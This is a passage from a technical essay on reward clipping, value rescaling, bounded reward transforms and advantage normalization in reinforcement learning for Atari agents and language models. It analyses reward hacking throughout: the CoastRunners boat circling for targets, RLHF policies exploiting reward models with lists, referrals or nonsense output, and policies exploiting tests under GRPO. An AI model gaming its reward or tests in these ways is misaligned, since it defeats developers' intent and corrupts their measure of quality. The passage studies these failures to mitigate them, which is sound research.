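Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions on the original scale the same. Pop-Art updates the statistics with each new target before the network learns from it, which limits the normalized size of an outlier. If each new target has a weight of $\beta$ in the running averages, the normalized target can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$, or about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$. If earlier targets had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a target of 1,600 would become about 99.8, and a target of 16 million would still be just below 100. The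 bound applies only to the size of the update, and the network still learns the full value over time.

They compared Pop-Art on unclipped rewards with published results for Double DQN, an improved DQN that used clipping. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of 57 games. On a scale set by random and human play, the median difference was 0.4 percentage points in its favor and the mean difference 34 points. Individual games moved a great deal in both directions:

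| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Unclipped with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts, as the pellet calculation would suggest. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the unclipped agent's choice partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents plan only about a dozen seconds ahead. Clipping helped here because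 a large immediate reward had led the unclipped agent to learn a worse strategy, though this isn't an exploit, since the mothership's points are a legitimate reward.

The unclipped agent scored below random play in Star Gunner, Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor. A preference for large rewards seems unlikely to explain this, so I'd guess that learning failed in these games.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) made a cleaner comparison in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. They trained agents that each played all 57 games, with and without clipping, and with and without Pop-Art. The base agent, IMPALA, learns from advantages. The table gives the median score across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is human level.

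| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Removing reward clipping severely hurt the agent's performance without Pop-Art normalization, but made little difference to the median score with it. Clipping therefore contributed mostly numerical stability here, which Pop-Art could provide without changing the objective.

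### Squashing without losing the order

Pohlen and colleagues took another route and compressed the value estimates with a function that has an inverse:

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01z.$$

The training target becomes

$$y = h\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(Q(s',a'))\big).$$

The algorithm uses the inverse of $h$ to return the next state's value to the original scale, adds the real reward, and compresses the total again with $h$. In the pellet example, the totals of 125 and 400 become 11.5 and 23.0, so the ghost is still worth more.

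In an ablation on six games, their agent did significantly worse without this transformation, and also when they replaced it with Pop-Art. They suggest that Pop-Art did worse because the training data included high-scoring human demonstrations from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that value rescaling became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, and that the agents using it included Agent57, then the state of the art.

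A stronger compression is the symlog function, with symexp as its inverse:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \operatorname{symexp}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right).$$

| Original value | Clipped | Value rescaling $h$ | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 1 | 23.0 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 199 | 9.2 |

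The order of compression and addition matters. Applying symlog to each reward before adding would give the five pellets a total of 16.3 and the ghost 6.0, so the agent would prefer the pellets, as the clipped agent does.

Pohlen and colleagues proved that $h$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the game is deterministic, so an exploit that works every time is still optimal if it was optimal before. The guarantee fails when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 400, and another gives 1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second action has the higher average reward, 500, but after compression its average is only 20.3, compared with 23.0 for the first. Value rescaling can therefore make an agent avoid a gamble with a rare large reward, whether that reward comes from a glitch or from good play.

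*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used symlog to compress large values in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on outcomes the model predicts. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of such agents. For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 predicts probabilities over a set of values spaced by symexp, the inverse of symlog, then averages those values on the original scale. It would value a 50% chance of 1,000 points at 500, so the compression helps the network learn without making it undervalue the gamble.

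DreamerV3 also divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, if that range exceeds 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few extreme returns would not shrink all the others. The agent can then keep learning from ordinary episodes, but the outliers stay large. If the range is 10, a single return of 10,000 still enters the update at about 1,000.

### An exploit made of ordinary rewards

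The boat that circled for power-ups comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along a race course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent's average score was 20% higher than human players'.

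OpenAI doesn't report whether it clipped the rewards, but clipping would not have removed the incentive to circle. Suppose that in 100 seconds the boat can hit 30 targets by circling or 20 by racing, and that each target is worth 100 points. Circling earns 3,000 points and racing earns 2,000. Clipping each reward to 1 reduces the totals to 30 and 20, so circling still earns 1.5 times as much.

Clipping could even make an obvious fix fail, such as adding a large bonus for finishing. With a bonus of 5,000 points, racing would earn 7,000 points and circling 3,000. But clipping would reduce the bonus to 1, and circling would still earn more, 30 to 21.

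The boat's exploit is one of *frequency*: it collects ordinary rewards far more often than the designers intended. A glitch that pays 10,000 points at once is an exploit of *magnitude*. Clipping limits how much an exploit can earn in one step, but not how often it can earn it. With a discount of 0.99, the most that an agent can collect in clipped rewards is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

A glitch that gives a reward on every step reaches the maximum return possible under clipping, while legitimate play that scores every tenth step has a return of about 10. Clipping therefore won't stop an exploit that gives very large rewards if the agent can repeat it quickly, because the agent still gains from how often it is rewarded.

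A limit on large advantages would do little better once the boat has learned to circle, because the critic would already predict the reward from each target, so the advantages would be small. A cap on the episode's score would have to be tight, since the exploit scored only 20% higher than human players.

The more direct remedy is to change the reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the final goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward equals the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course, so a boat that returns to where it started gets no net reward for the loop.

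No published game experiment appears to measure exploitation with and without reward clipping. The Atari comparisons don't measure it because they judge agents by the game's score, which an exploit raises. The nearest result is for language models. *ODIN* (2024) uses response length as an indicator of reward hacking and reports that clipping helps, but it tested PPO's clip on the probability ratio, which leaves the reward unchanged. Researchers could test reward clipping directly in CoastRunners by training the same agent with and without it and counting how often the agent finishes the race.

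## Ceilings and saturating rewards for language models

The boat in CoastRunners could get around a cap on each reward by collecting many small ones. A language model usually gets one score for a whole response, so a cap on that score limits everything the response can earn. The cap is hard to choose because reward-model scores have no natural zero. A cap of 5 could be far too strict for one reward model and have no effect on another.

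### The transforms and their formulas

In the table, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores seen so far in training, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of those scores. The reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, usually one from the model before reinforcement learning.

| Transform | Formula | Upper limit |
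|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ | $c$ |
| Running clip | $\operatorname{clip}(r,\, \mu - s,\, \mu + s)$ | $\mu + s$, which moves |
| Standardization | $(r - \mu)/s$ | none |
| Min-max | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{0.85})$ | 0 |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m})$ | 1 |

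The log-sigmoid's reference is the 85th percentile of the reference scores for the prompt. PAR averages over $M$ reference responses.

Clipping rewards using running statistics came to language models from game-playing agents. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) credits the idea to Mnih and gives a version that standardizes the reward score and then clips it to $[-\delta, \delta]$. It recommends combining a loose bound with other constraints, because the reward model and human evaluators disagreed too often for the bound to be set precisely.

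The next table shows what four scores become if the reference response scores 0 and the 85th percentile is 1.

| Score | Fixed ceiling of 5 | Sigmoid (PAR) | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −1.313 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.313 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | −0.018 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

On the raw scale, an exploit that scores 20 gets four times the reward of a good answer that scores 5. Under the ceiling they get the same reward, and under PAR the exploit gets 0.7% more. Both methods would treat an excellent answer that scored 20 the same way. Min-max doesn't shrink the exploit's lead. If the scores so far have ranged from 0 to 20, the good answer gets 0.25 and the exploit gets 1, still four times as much.

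The sigmoid also flattens at the bottom. It maps scores of −5 and −10 to 0.0067 and 0.00005, so PAR barely rewards the policy for improving a terrible answer to a bad one. The log-sigmoid keeps the two scores about 5 points apart.

### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

The log-sigmoid has a derivation behind it, by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. The reward model puts the probability of that at

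$$p = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

They want the trained policy to sample responses from the starting model $\pi_0$, but reweighted toward the good ones:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p^{1/\beta}.$$

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{u/\beta}$. If $u$ is the log-sigmoid of the centered score, then $u = \log p$, where $p$ is the sigmoid of that score, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0 p^{1/\beta}$.

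Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. People would hardly notice the difference, but with $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. The log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01, and so does PAR, which uses the win probability $p$ itself as the reward. The two transforms differ for poor responses, where an improvement from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the odds by 10 under the log-sigmoid but by only 1.09 under PAR.

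Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on a small PaLM 2 model, trained with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They varied the strength of the KL penalty so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. At every distance, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than the raw score, whether measured by a larger reward model or by a separate PaLM 2 judge. The judge's result is stronger evidence, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxy and could share its flaws.

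They also counted how often two known exploits appeared. Policies trained on raw scores tended to format answers as lists when the goal was helpfulness, and to tell people to consult a professional when the goal was harmlessness. Both exploits were much less common with the log-sigmoid. The higher win rate at equal KL divergence is stronger evidence, since slower learning alone shouldn't produce it.

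Centering was essential. Centering alone made no difference, but the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw score. Suppose the responses to one prompt score between 0 and 2, and equally good responses to another prompt score between 6 and 8. An uncentered log-sigmoid leaves a gap of 0.57 between the best and worst responses to the first prompt but only 0.002 for the second, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the second prompt. A single fixed ceiling for all prompts has a similar weakness.

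The transform also helps when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one response beats its references with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so with probability 0.99 on one but only 0.45 on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum. With the log-sigmoid and $\beta = 1$, training favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because an extreme score on one property can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

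### The PAR study

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed PAR and compared it with seven other methods. They used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 training examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. They first fine-tuned the model on preferred responses, then trained a reward model that picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. Finally, they ran PPO for one pass through the prompts, with settings tuned to keep the proxy reward rising. Those settings make reward hacking more likely than it might be in a cautious training run.

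Four of the seven baselines are transforms: standardization, the running clip, min-max and the log-sigmoid. The other three change the reward model. ODIN separates length from quality, Reg penalizes large scores during reward model training, and WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the win rates are corrected for judges' preference for longer ones. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

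| Method | Win rate at end of epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint | Average length at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2,008 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3,096 |
| Standardization | 0.03% | 69.9% | 3,183 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% | 3,672 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% | 1,868 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1,556 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% | 1,073 |
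| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1,207 |

The model trained with plain PPO ended up producing nonsense. When prompted for slides about chip design in aerospace, it replied with ornate jargon about cosmic threads and celestial gardens.

At their best checkpoints, however, all the methods did about equally well. Plain PPO reached 70.5% before it collapsed, about the same as PAR's final 70.8%. PAR's best checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower than its final one, so gaps of that size are probably noise. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise peak performance. It keeps the policy near the peak for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. This is more useful to developers who can't measure true quality throughout training, since those who can could get the same result by stopping plain PPO early.

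The plateau lasted through a second epoch for PAR, but not for min-max or WARM. With Llama3-8B and Anthropic's dialogues, however, PAR kept a win rate above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, then showed signs of hacking toward the end. Fu and colleagues expect any method to fail if training continues long enough.

PAR needs little extra data, since one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. An uncentered sigmoid, which uses no reference, did much worse. This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding on centering.

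Changing the algorithm or the model weakened the result. Under GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than the raw reward late in training, and on Qwen3-4B-Base it had no evident effect. All the experiments used dialogue data, so they don't show how PAR would do on code or mathematics.

Wang and colleagues reported good results for the log-sigmoid, but they compared policies at the same KL divergence. Fu and colleagues compared them after the same amount of training, so the log-sigmoid's 47.6% doesn't necessarily contradict those results. In the example with references at 0 and 1, the log-sigmoid is between 2.5 and 2.9 times as steep as PAR for scores from 0 to 5. With the same KL penalty, it would therefore push the policy further from its starting point. The log-sigmoid also had the highest win rate at its best checkpoint, though the lead is small enough to be noise.

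### Why one clip failed and another helped

In a separate two-epoch experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced the reward with $\min(r, 5)$ and got a higher win rate than with plain PPO. The running clip also limits the reward, but its win rate ended at 0.0%.

The likely reason is that the running clip's limits rise as the policy's scores rise. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The window runs from −1 to 1, so scores of 5 and 20 both become 1. At first, this is stricter than a fixed ceiling of 5. But the policy gains by moving its typical score from 0 toward 1, which raises the mean and moves the window up. By the time the mean is 6, the window runs from 5 to 7. A response that scores 7 now earns 2 points more than one that scores 5, so the policy still has a reason to push higher. With a fixed ceiling of 5, both responses earn 5 at any point in training.

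This explanation is an inference, because Fu and colleagues didn't compare a moving window with a fixed one of the same width. A direct test would freeze $\mu$ and $s$ at their initial values and leave everything else unchanged.

Min-max complicates the explanation, since its limits move too and it still ended at 67.0%. It may have worked by effectively strengthening the KL penalty. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, min-max divides the reward by 20 but leaves the penalty unchanged. This has the same optimum as keeping the reward and multiplying the penalty by 20. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Standardization divides by the standard deviation, which is usually much smaller than the full range, so it would strengthen the penalty much less.

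The level of the ceiling also matters. Under plain PPO, standardization, the running clip and the log-sigmoid, hacking began when the average proxy reward reached about 6. A ceiling of 5 is just below that threshold, which min-max and PAR never exceeded. The study therefore doesn't show that PAR yields better answers than plain PPO at the same proxy reward. Developers also face a practical problem, because finding the threshold required a judge that could recognize bad answers.

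PAR's reward is the reward model's predicted chance that a response beats the reference. Fu and colleagues compared this prediction with the actual win rate and found that the two agreed up to about 0.8, beyond which the win rate fell. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores after they stop indicating better answers, which may be why it delays hacking without preventing it.

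A bounded reward can also fail because of its shape. Fu and colleagues tried a shifted sigmoid, $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the score minus the reference score. It has the same limits as PAR, 0 and 1, but a typical early response, with $x$ near 0, earns only 0.0001. A response with $x = 3$ earns 0.5, and one with $x = 6$ earns almost 1, so nearly all the reward early in training goes to outliers. This version had lower win rates at the start and showed hacking later. Fu and colleagues concluded from such comparisons that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

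### Does the bound work by steadying the critic?

Fu and colleagues explain PAR's success partly through PPO's critic, which learns by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual return. Very large rewards make the returns vary more, which makes them harder to predict. The critic's errors then distort the advantages and cause overly aggressive updates.

A bound greatly reduces this variance. If 99 responses score 0 and one scores 20, the variance of the raw scores is about 4. PAR, with a reference score of 0, reduces it to about 0.0025. The critic's loss was also steadier during training with PAR than with plain PPO. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which has no critic, and this fits their account.

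Their theoretical results add less support. One theorem bounds the variance of the return by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but this bound is infinite at $\gamma = 1$, the discount in their listed PPO settings. Bounding the reward still limits its variance, since a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Another theorem proves that the sigmoid gives the policy gradient the lowest variance, but only among rewards whose average equals the sigmoid. It doesn't compare PAR with min-max or the log-sigmoid. It also assumes that the reward model's predicted preferences are correct, which is no longer true once the policy exploits the reward model.

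The collapse under standardization is harder to explain by the critic account. Standardized rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, so the critic's targets were moderate in size, yet the policy still ended at 0.03%. Standardization still leaves an incentive to raise the score without limit. This suggests that the critic is at most part of the explanation, and that PAR also helps by removing most of that incentive.

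A later experiment in video generation supports this, because it used no critic. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, trained a video model to produce clips in the style of Japanese animation. The training method, VADER, sends the gradient of the reward directly back through the generator. They replaced the raw score $R$ with

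$$B(R) = -\eta \log\!\left(1 + e^{(T-R)/\eta}\right).$$

With $\eta = 1$, this is the log-sigmoid of $R - T$. They set $T$ to the 75th percentile of the scores of real clips in the target style and $\eta$ to half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and kept both fixed during training. The table compares the results on a style measure and two video-quality benchmarks.

| Model | Style | VBench | VideoScore2 |
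|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3 | 0.617 | 3.88 |
| Raw reward | 69.5 | 0.577 | 3.91 |
| Bounded reward | 68.7 | 0.589 | 4.00 |

The bounded reward gave slightly better quality but slightly less of the target style. Optimizing the raw reward less strongly might have produced the same tradeoff, and Weng and colleagues didn't compare the two rewards at equal style scores. In a similar test on images, quality fell late in training with the raw reward but not with the bounded one.

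### How GRPO can cancel the bound

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect of any linear rescaling. Min-max scaling and standardization therefore have no effect if they use the same running statistics for the whole group. With a pass/fail reward, a sigmoid has no effect either, because it maps 0 and 1 to two other numbers and the division restores the original advantages.

A curved transform still matters when the scores in a group vary. Suppose eight responses score 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 20, the last being an exploit, and the reference response scores 0. GRPO gives them these advantages:

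| Score | Raw reward | Ceiling of 5 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −0.87 | −1.16 |
| 1 | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 2.63 | 2.30 | 1.53 |

With raw rewards, the exploit raises the mean so much that training discourages even the legitimate answers that score 2. The ceiling and the sigmoid both give those answers positive advantages. The exploit still has the largest advantage, but by a smaller margin.

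The sigmoid loses this benefit once the policy's ordinary responses score highly. Suppose seven responses score 6 and an exploit scores 20. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.9975 and almost exactly 1, a difference of 0.0025. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has shrunk in proportion, so the exploit's advantage is 2.65, the same as with raw rewards. A hard ceiling of 5 would make all eight rewards equal and every advantage zero, which would keep GRPO from reinforcing the exploit but also from learning anything from that group.

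*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this problem in language-model agents that received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The total bonus per episode was capped at a small fixed amount. But GRPO standardized the bonuses across as many as 200 steps, which produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, where the maximum possible was about 14. Making the bonus smaller would not have helped, because the standard deviation would have shrunk with it.

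For this reason, when Weng and colleagues combined GRPO with their bounded reward, they changed it to divide by a number measured at the start of each training stage and held fixed until the next. As the scores in a group approach the target, the differences between them shrink, and with a fixed divisor the updates shrink too. On a smaller video model, the style score rose from 67.2 with standard GRPO to 71.7, while VideoScore2 stayed about the same, at 3.95 and 3.94. The fixed divisor may not have caused the improvement, because they also raised the target in stages and rebalanced the training signal across the steps of video generation.

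*GOPO* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the scores with their ranks within the group, which keeps every advantage between −2 and 2. An exploit that scores 20 gets no larger an advantage than one that narrowly beats the next response, but it still gets the largest advantage in its group.

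## Advantage normalization and PPO's clipping

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo a bound on the reward, but it also limits the advantage, because no response in a small group can lie many standard deviations above the group's mean. PPO's clip instead limits how far each round of training moves a response's probability. Many training pipelines for language models already use one or both, mainly to keep training stable, so any protection against exploits is a side benefit.

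### Normalizing over a batch or over a group

"Advantage normalization" refers to two operations that treat outliers differently. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) lists this among the steps that research papers don't always mention. GRPO does the same arithmetic separately for each prompt's responses.

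Suppose a batch holds two groups of eight responses with pass/fail rewards. One response passes in the first group and four pass in the second. The batch column below shows the centered rewards normalized over all 16 responses.

| Response | Reward minus group mean | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lone pass | 0.875 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| A failure in the same group | −0.125 | −0.29 | −0.38 |
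| A pass in the even group | 0.5 | 1.18 | 1 |
| A failure in the even group | −0.5 | −1.18 | −1 |

Batch normalization divides every advantage by 0.42, so the lone pass still has 1.75 times the advantage of a pass in the even group. Group normalization divides the lone pass's group by 0.33 and the even group by 0.5, which raises that ratio to 2.65. If the lone pass is an exploit, group normalization increases its weight relative to ordinary successes on other prompts.

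Once the policy has nearly mastered its training prompts, real differences between responses shrink. Batch normalization then divides the advantages by a small standard deviation, which enlarges whatever remains, including errors in the critic's estimates. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removed this normalization from PPO and got a similar training reward but better results on a separate mathematics test, AIME 2025. The largest advantages grew during training with normalization but stayed small without it.

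The choice of normalization may not matter much for ordinary performance. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compared minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization. It found no significant difference in test performance or in how response length grew, but it didn't count exploits.

### The largest advantage a group allows

Standardized advantages in a group of $G$ responses have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so

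$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = G.$$

Let one response have advantage $a$. The other $G-1$ advantages then add up to $-a$. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squares of the others add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit is 2.65 for a group of eight, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. A response reaches it when all the others have the same score. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives slightly smaller values, up to 2.47 for a group of eight.)

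The same proof applies to a batch, but the limit is too high to help much. In a batch of 1,024 responses, one advantage can reach 32. Suppose 1,023 rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit scores 100. After batch normalization, the exploit's advantage is still about 30, and every other advantage is less than a third of what it would have been without the exploit.

### Why rare successes get the most weight

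With pass/fail rewards the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of the group that passes. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a pass gets

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With one pass in eight, $p = 1/8$ and the pass gets $\sqrt{7}$, exactly the largest value the group allows. The table compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, the variant that leaves out the division.

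| Passes among eight | GRPO, pass | GRPO, failure | Dr. GRPO, pass | Dr. GRPO, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

So under pass/fail rewards, the limit on outliers does not reduce a rare exploit's advantage. The exploit gets the full 2.65, and so does a correct solution to a problem the policy almost never solves.

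The last row matters once most responses use an exploit. Suppose seven of the eight responses exploit the tests and the eighth is an honest attempt that fails. The honest attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update pushes it down seven times as hard as it pushes any single exploit up. Dr. GRPO keeps that ratio but makes both advantages smaller.

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes GRPO's formula as having its strongest effect on prompts where nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail. That is true of individual advantages, but a group's combined effect is strongest when half the responses pass.

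### Dropping the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO to remove two biases they found in GRPO. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Averaging the loss over the length of each response reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. When they removed both divisions, training stopped producing steadily longer wrong answers, and the model maintained its reasoning performance. Because they made both changes at once and the improvement was in length, their main result shows little about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

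Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, isolate that part. If the policy passes a prompt with probability $p$, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$ over prompts. GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The slope is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. GRPO therefore gives five times as much weight to a small increase in the pass rate on the harder prompt, whether the increase comes from honest solutions or from an exploit, because both earn the same reward. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to extremely hard or easy prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

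Bay and Yearick also ran both methods on 6,000 simulated prompts, each with a single adjustable pass rate. GRPO raised the pass rates of the hardest prompts, but without the division, Dr. GRPO stalled on them. A developer who trusts the tests would want GRPO's behavior here, because the policy has the most to learn from those prompts.

Leaving out the division also helps less against exploits than the drop in advantages would suggest. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that it shrinks the advantage of a lone passing response by nearly three times in a group of eight, and by up to ten times in groups of 64 to 128. But much of that reduction applies to every response, and Adam largely cancels such uniform changes. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AdamW, the usual version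 of the optimizer, when there is no KL penalty and a small stabilizing constant is negligible.

The remaining difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is in relative weight. Under GRPO, the only passing response in a group of eight has 2.65 times the advantage of a passing response in an evenly split group. Under Dr. GRPO, it has 1.75 times the advantage, so its relative weight is about a third lower, including when the response is an exploit.

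### Standardization preserves the order

GRPO's standardization cancels any uniform scaling of the rewards but keeps their order, so the response with the highest reward always gets the highest advantage. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that if an exploit scores above an honest answer, GRPO therefore favors the exploit, whatever the size of the gap.

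Their alternative uses normalization to prevent this. A preference model scores each response on three dimensions, roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The algorithm standardizes each dimension within the group, then takes a weighted sum. In a group of eight, no dimension can then contribute more than 2.65 times its weight. If each weight is 1 and a padded answer gets 2.65 on one dimension but −1.5 on each of the other two, its total is −0.35, so the update makes that answer less likely. If the raw scores had been added first, one very large score could have outweighed the other two.

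A model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. Its answers were also shorter. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization, because the method uses a different reward model and adjusts the weights and the KL penalty when one dimension starts to dominate. The method also works only against exploits that score badly on at least one dimension, so an answer that fooled the preference model on all three would still get the largest advantage.

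### One extreme reward flattens all the others

The cap on an outlier's advantage works by enlarging the divisor, and every response in the group shares that divisor. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, describe what happens when one reward in a group grows without limit and the rest stay fixed. The outlier's advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, and all the others approach the same value, $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. The difference between any two ordinary responses $i$ and $k$ is

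$$A_i - A_k = \frac{r_i - r_k}{s},$$

where $s$ is the group's standard deviation. As the outlier grows, $s$ grows with it and the difference goes to zero.

The group from the discussion of ceilings has seven legitimate scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, and here the exploit's score varies.

| Exploit's score | Exploit's advantage | Advantage of a 2 | Advantage of a 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
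| 3 | 1.78 | 0.83 | −1.07 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 0.40 | −0.87 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 2.63 | −0.20 | −0.51 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.03 |

When the exploit's score rises from 20 to 200, its advantage barely changes, but the gap between the advantages of the best and worst legitimate answers shrinks to a tenth of its size. The update now discourages both answers almost equally. A single extreme score, whether from a reward glitch or a legitimate answer, can thus remove nearly everything the policy would have learned from the other seven responses.

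This problem doesn't arise with pass/fail rewards, where all failures have the same score. It matters for learned reward models and for tests that give partial credit. Li and colleagues address the problem by using a robust baseline and limiting each response's distance from it. Both methods belong with medians and other robust estimators.

### What PPO's clip does to a large advantage

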